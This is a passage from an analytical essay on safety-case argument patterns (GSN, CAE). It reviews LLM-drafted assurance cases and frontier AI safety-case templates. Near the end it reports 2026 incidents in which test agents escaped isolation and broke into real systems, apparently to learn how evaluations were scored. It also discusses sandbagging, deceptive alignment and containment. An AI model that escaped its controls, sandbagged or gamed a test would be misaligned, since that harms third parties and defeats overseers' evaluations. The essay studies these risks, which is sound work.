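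The models did very badly when given only a bare request and no pattern, sometimes inventing types of element that GSN doesn't have. Odu and colleagues then tried eight combinations of help, running each model five times on each system, which produced 320 arguments. The best combination consisted of the pattern, the rules for reading it, facts about the system and the worked example. GPT-4o's results with that combination follow. The similarity scores are medians, with a maximum of 1 for a perfect match, and the ratings run from 1, "totally reasonable", to 5, "unreasonable".

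| System | Similarity of wording | Similarity of meaning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.77 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Underwater robot | 0.80 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

The similarity scores compare the output with the experts' version, which is a weak test of an argument. The generated argument for the messaging server was worded very differently from the experts' and the one for the robot was close, yet the two raters, both study authors, found them about equally reasonable. All the expert versions were also public before the models' training cutoff, so the training data may have included them.

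The models had particular trouble with repeated goals. The robot's pattern combined the ALARP pattern with another, and the experts' argument had 24 elements. In one comparison, GPT-4o produced 42 elements and GPT-4 Turbo produced 18. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a goal once that the experts had repeated three times. GPT-4o repeated it correctly, but also wrote support for two copies that the experts had left undeveloped. That support could be a helpful draft if it was real. If it wasn't, it could be a serious fault, because a reviewer who sees an undeveloped goal at least knows that nobody has made the argument yet.

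Both models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. The closest recent work covers related tasks. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review GSN arguments instead of writing them. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes made things up or gave comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

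*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that used a company's technical documents to write 70 arguments that a wildfire monitor complied with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model small enough to run on local computers, so the documents could stay there. It wrote its arguments in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the other main notation for safety cases, and didn't use GSN patterns. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86.2%) pointed to a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as signs of gaps in the company's documentation. The figure measures traceability and not correctness, as they stress, so a citation to the wrong test report would still count.

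Newer models would presumably handle repeats better than GPT-4 Turbo did. A better model could also search documents for a missing hazard, which Denney and Pai's algorithm can't do. But fluent text makes a weak argument harder to spot, so a model that helps the writer may make the reviewer's job harder.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

A more basic objection applies to all safety cases. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, because safety engineering is most useful when it finds hazards.

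Patterns look especially vulnerable to this. The conclusion is in the top box before anyone has studied the system, and the remaining boxes show what would support it. Hawkins and Kelly's fourth question works against this, because it requires engineers to look for failures at every tier. But they look for those failures in order to complete an argument that the software is safe, and they may be tempted to stop once every box is filled.

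Version 3 of the GSN standard provides a partial remedy with its notation for recording challenges, which the working group connects with earlier criticism of bias in safety cases. A dashed arrow with an open head runs from a counter-argument or item of counter-evidence to the element or link it disputes. If the challenge succeeds, engineers draw a cross over its target. They can also use the notation to dispute a challenge.

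Yu and colleagues distinguish two forms of challenge, rebuttal and undercutting. Suppose the Wildcat's engineers claimed that the vehicle stays on a safe path for up to 30 seconds without GPS, and cited test drives as evidence. A critic could rebut the claim by arguing that it is false, perhaps with a recording of the vehicle leaving its path after 20 seconds. Or the critic could undercut the evidence by pointing out that all the tests took place on dry ground, where the vehicle didn't skid. The claim might still be true, but the tests would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

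The notation keeps an objection visible after the meeting where someone raised it, but a team that wants its system approved has little reason to draw crosses on its own diagram. The remedy therefore depends on giving that job to people who gain nothing from approval. Pattern authors could help by using the pitfalls heading, one of the thirteen that Kelly and McDermid prescribe, to list the challenges that succeeded against earlier uses of a pattern.

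### Nimrod and the paperwork problem

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the loss. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

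Haddon-Cave warned users of GSN and CAE against assuming the conclusion and then looking for support when they should be analysing the risk, though he did not blame argument patterns. His warning is close to Leveson's point. He also wanted safety cases to be short and "home-grown" by people who know the equipment.

Denney and Pai expect automation to free engineers for work that needs judgement, such as choosing a pattern and deciding what evidence it requires. They also point out that a reviewer can look for fallacies in one compact pattern instead of in the much larger argument it generates. The avionics developers' remark about their misdirected effort suggests that a good pattern can also cut paperwork. But Kelly and McDermid worried about cut and paste even when engineers had to do it by hand, and with automation a team that already believes its aircraft is safe could produce a complete-looking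 safety case in an afternoon.

### Good form and bad arguments

A tidy diagram can also make a safety argument seem more trustworthy than it is. Version 3 of the GSN standard therefore emphasises that users also need a process of review and challenge. Formal methods don't remove the problem. According to Odu and colleagues, Graydon's 2015 survey of twenty studies proposing formal safety arguments found that most offered speculation about the benefits without concrete proof.

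Review only partly answers these objections. Yu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Kelly, describe how reviewers faced with hundreds of pages can end up checking the presentation rather than the argument. Kelly's review method has four stages: understand the argument, check that it is well formed, check that it contains enough detail to be judged, and then try to defeat it. Software like Denney and Pai's can do most of the second stage. A reviewer who sees that an argument has passed that check could easily feel that the hard part is over, even though the fourth stage, which might reveal a missing cut-off valve, hasn't begun.

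At that stage, the standard also lets an engineer put a small black square on any link, or on an item of evidence or context, and attach a separate argument for trusting it. On the avionics diagram, a square between the unit tests and the safety property would have required the developers to give a reason to think that the class design captured the property, and they didn't yet have one.

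## Safety case templates for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do. They can't trace a safety property down through a design, as the avionics team tried to, so most of their claims about a model's safety depend on tests. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an argument that leads from such tests to a decision to release a model. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body.

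Their template uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. They considered this the simplest kind of argument and the one developers of the time mostly relied on, explicitly or implicitly. Developers could instead argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm (control) or that a capable model would reliably behave well (trustworthiness). They called the template a proof of concept and said they were significantly uncertain about the details.

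### From cyber risk to a test score

The main claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Goemans and colleagues split this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques, and one about novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years' experience.

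Evaluators cannot have an AI model attack a real power station to test its hacking ability, so they use proxy tasks called capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string hidden in a practice system. One suite of exercises tests finding weaknesses, and the other tests exploiting them. Evaluators choose whether the model works alone, works with hints from a person, or assists human volunteers. The scores are the evidence at the base of the safety argument.

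Suppose a suite has 40 tasks, of which non-experts with a search engine solve 6 and apprentices solve 14. If non-experts using the model solve 10, their score has risen by two-thirds, but the claim still holds for that suite because the template counts only reaching a higher tier of attacker as "uplift". If better software tools around the model later raise the score to 15, the claim fails.

Each step down depends on a side-claim, and Goemans and colleagues record challenges ("defeaters") that could undermine it.

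| Step | Side-claim | Recorded challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk to risk models | The developer has picked the right risk models | Governments may keep attack methods secret |
| Risk models to proxy tasks | The tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks | Evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly |
| Proxy tasks to scores | Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better data or techniques |

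The last side-claim could fail because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

Nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, so the developer instead supplies evidence that it monitors for them, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline in an emergency. The recorded challenges are that harm may occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

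### What the side-claims leave open

Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown diagram had no goal stating that its list was complete. The cyber template improves on this by including such a claim at nearly every breakdown. But Goemans and colleagues leave three of these claims as assumptions, including the claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover everything. They call that claim logically true because the two categories are opposites.

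The definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are both well understood and currently observed, while a novel one uses speculative AI capabilities for methods currently unknown. An attack that defenders have seen but don't yet understand fits neither. Kelly and McDermid listed this kind of gap between classes as a pitfall of the ALARP pattern.

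The choice of risk models is also open to question. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" ones, because an AI model that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning seems less plausible for a tool than for a human apprentice, who learns the basics first. A model might confuse a beginner and still save an expert weeks of tedious work. Goemans and colleagues also point out that a skilled attacker could build a model into an agent that is more capable than the attacker using the model directly.

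They also acknowledge that their claims are binary, when a developer would hold each with some degree of confidence. The difference matters in a long argument, because if ten independent claims each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%.

### A mostly indirect debt to York

Goemans and colleagues wrote the template in CAE, a notation from the consultancy Adelard, because its diagrams are simpler than GSN's. Their two methods for breaking down a claim come from earlier CAE work. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as a test suite in place of a real attack. They credit the overall structure to templates that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021, mainly for self-driving vehicles.

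The template paper cites Kelly three times: a 2017 handbook chapter for the definition of a safety case, a 2007 paper on reviewing arguments, and a 2004 introduction to GSN written with Weaver. None of the titles mentions patterns. The template therefore drew general ideas about safety cases from York, while its form came through CAE. It is a template only in a loose sense, since a developer would have to supply nearly all the evidence.

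### The template in 2026

Goemans and colleagues noted that no earlier release of a language model had led to novel cyberattacks. They called the danger from systems acting on their own speculative and suggested it as a topic for later research.

By September 2026, the premise that a model lacks dangerous capabilities no longer held for the strongest models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that the model gives no uplift to a data analyst.

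During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to target it. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

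None of this strictly contradicts the remark about earlier releases, because the break-ins happened in testing. They fall outside the template, which defines a cyberattack as malicious activity and lists only people, companies and states as attackers. An agent trying to find out how a test is scored doesn't fit the definition or the list well.

Worse, the tests that supply the template's evidence are the kind of activity that caused the harm. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to draw out a model's full ability, if necessary by giving it tools such as a web browser. The more thoroughly evaluators do this, the more damage the model can do if it escapes, and the template includes no claim that the testing is safe.

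Kelly and McDermid would have required a note on applicability. For this template it might read:

- Use this argument only if the system, without safeguards and with the best available tools, stays below the next tier of attacker on every chosen task suite.
- The argument covers people who misuse a released system. It doesn't cover actions the system takes by itself, or anything that happens during testing.
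- Withdraw the argument if a new version, tool or technique takes the system over a threshold.

The first condition would have ruled out the template for Astra. Under the second, a developer would have had to write a separate argument about containment. That requirement would not itself have contained anything, and nothing indicates that either company was relying on this template. A developer also can't be sure that the first condition holds until the tests are over, so the argument about containment has to come before the tests.

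Most of these limits are in the paper, but scattered through the introduction, a footnote and the suggestions for further research, so someone who copied only the diagram would miss them.

### Four patterns from 112 studies

A developer that can no longer argue inability needs another form of argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, looked for reusable forms in 112 studies. They also use CAE, but they cite Kelly's thesis and early work on patterns directly. They found that many safety cases claim a system is no worse than some baseline but don't address whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release.

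Their template is a menu of types of claim, argument and evidence. They combine these into four patterns:

- **Discovery-driven evaluation** is for hazards that developers find only by testing. They explain each hazard, fix it, and show that the remaining rate of failure is below a threshold.
- **Marginal risk without ground truth** is for tasks with no agreed right answer. The developers compare the system with whatever it replaces.
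- **Continuous evolution** is for systems that keep changing. The developers compare each version with an earlier one or an alternative, and track safety indicators in use.
- **Threshold comparator** is for systems that must meet several numerical limits. The developers declare in advance how they will combine the limits and which take priority.

The marginal-risk pattern has the fullest illustration. Its top claim is that system X is at least as safe as comparator Z for task Y. The developers first show that X and Z are doing the same job under the same conditions. They then compare them in three ways: on predictability, such as whether X gives the same answer to a reworded question; on capability in tasks that matter for safety; and in "games", where people or other AI systems try to make X fail. They combine the results into a measure of risk, R, and show with a stated level of confidence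 that

Δ = R(X) − R(Z) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest increase in risk they will accept. Finally, they justify the choice of Z as a yardstick.

Lee and colleagues applied this to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two officials normally score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the bid and the scoring criteria without training on past decisions. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8%. The difference of −0.2 percentage points was below the 5% limit, so they concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

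The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If the percentages count whole tenders, the difference is less than half a tender, and a rough 95% interval around it would extend about three percentage points either way. That is enough to show that the AI isn't more than five points worse, but not that it is slightly better. The five-point limit is also generous. The formula applies it to the difference, so human–AI pairs could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still count as "at least as" reliable as humans at 3%. In one place, Lee and colleagues instead compare the limit with the 2.8% rate itself, which is a different test.

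Consistency may be the wrong measure, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The pattern's other comparisons are meant to catch this, but the case study gives a figure only for inconsistency and has no results from adversarial games. It also omits the argument for the comparator, on the grounds that procurement policy already accepts human reviewers. This omission is similar to the fault Lee and colleagues found in other safety cases.

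Comparing each version only with the previous one also risks missing a gradual decline. If each update is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten updates could make the system ten points worse without any of them failing. Developers using the continuous-evolution pattern would also need to compare new versions with a fixed early one.

### Three objections from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from York, criticise the whole approach in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no longer a reason to expect success if the researchers adopt the name without the methods.

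Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because safety cases are meant to let the argument fit the system. They are criticizing a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, and their objection mostly doesn't apply to the cyber template. In that template, Goemans and colleagues let the developer choose the risk models, tasks and thresholds, and require a procedure for revising the case when threats change. A regulator could still turn the template's example thresholds into rules, though Goemans and colleagues don't propose this.

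Feakins and colleagues name the cyber template when they object to claims that rest on evidence without argument. The template's claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence about monitoring, revision and emergency procedures. The objection is too strict as a rule of notation, because in Kelly and McDermid's own control system example, the claim that a hazard has been eliminated rests directly on formal verification. But formal verification is relevant to whether the hazard is gone, while evidence that a company is watching for attacks doesn't show that there won't be any.

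The missing step is an argument that the company would catch an attack before it did unacceptable damage. Goemans and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that harm could happen faster than the company can respond and say that a full safety case should address this possibility, but that leaves the claim unsupported.

The objection to making the safety argument only at deployment has held up best. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Goemans and colleagues say their template is for deployment decisions. They add that assurance before deployment matters too, and that developers of more capable systems could use safety cases to decide whether to start or continue training. After the break-ins, using safety cases for training decisions looks more urgent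 than using them for deployment decisions.

### An argument over two AI hazards

Feakins and colleagues present their own GSN argument, whose top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this goal by addressing two hazardous events: CBRN capabilities, the ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and evidence supports every goal.

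This argument is based directly on the York argument over hazards. Dividing it by lifecycle stage corrects the main weakness of the cyber template. Evidence about development could include the removal of dangerous material from training data, which tests at release would not show.

The hazard list is still incomplete. Feakins and colleagues say that these are two of many possible events, so the argument can't yet support its top goal. They also use their terms inconsistently. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Both items are capabilities rather than events, so by these definitions they look more like hazards. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can estimate a frequency for an event but not for a capability.

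### ALARP when the harm could be catastrophic

Feakins and colleagues also raise a difficulty for any risk assessment that multiplies probability by severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty by giving the developer a point at which to stop.

If the severity really is infinite, any measure that lowers the probability at all has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every such measure, including not building the model.

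A finite figure makes the calculation possible but not very useful. At the £2 million per life used for the press, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to £16,000 trillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of this by one in a million would be worth £16 billion, and with a gross disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend £160 billion on it. If the true reduction were one in a billion, that spending would fall to £160 million. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits on risk for a similar reason.

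ALARP also applies only to tolerable risks, and the press's limit can't determine whether a catastrophic risk is tolerable. A 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would be below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for each individual, yet it amounts to an average of 4 million deaths a year. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much risk to tolerate. For catastrophic risks, that decision matters more than ALARP, which can be applied only after it is made.

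### What developers do now

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. OpenAI has moved towards using them earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

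Researchers have begun to reuse each other's arguments. Feakins and colleagues say the cyber template's approach comes from types of argument that Clymer and colleagues had set out. Lee and colleagues describe a system for keeping safety cases up to date, which its designers demonstrated on a cyber template. According to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training guidelines give its safety cases a common outline of alignment training, containment and monitoring. This outline could become a pattern if OpenAI stated the claims that connect its parts and explained when they apply.

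The guidelines also address confirmation bias. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. The dissenting reviewer and everyone with a veto still work for the company that wants the model.
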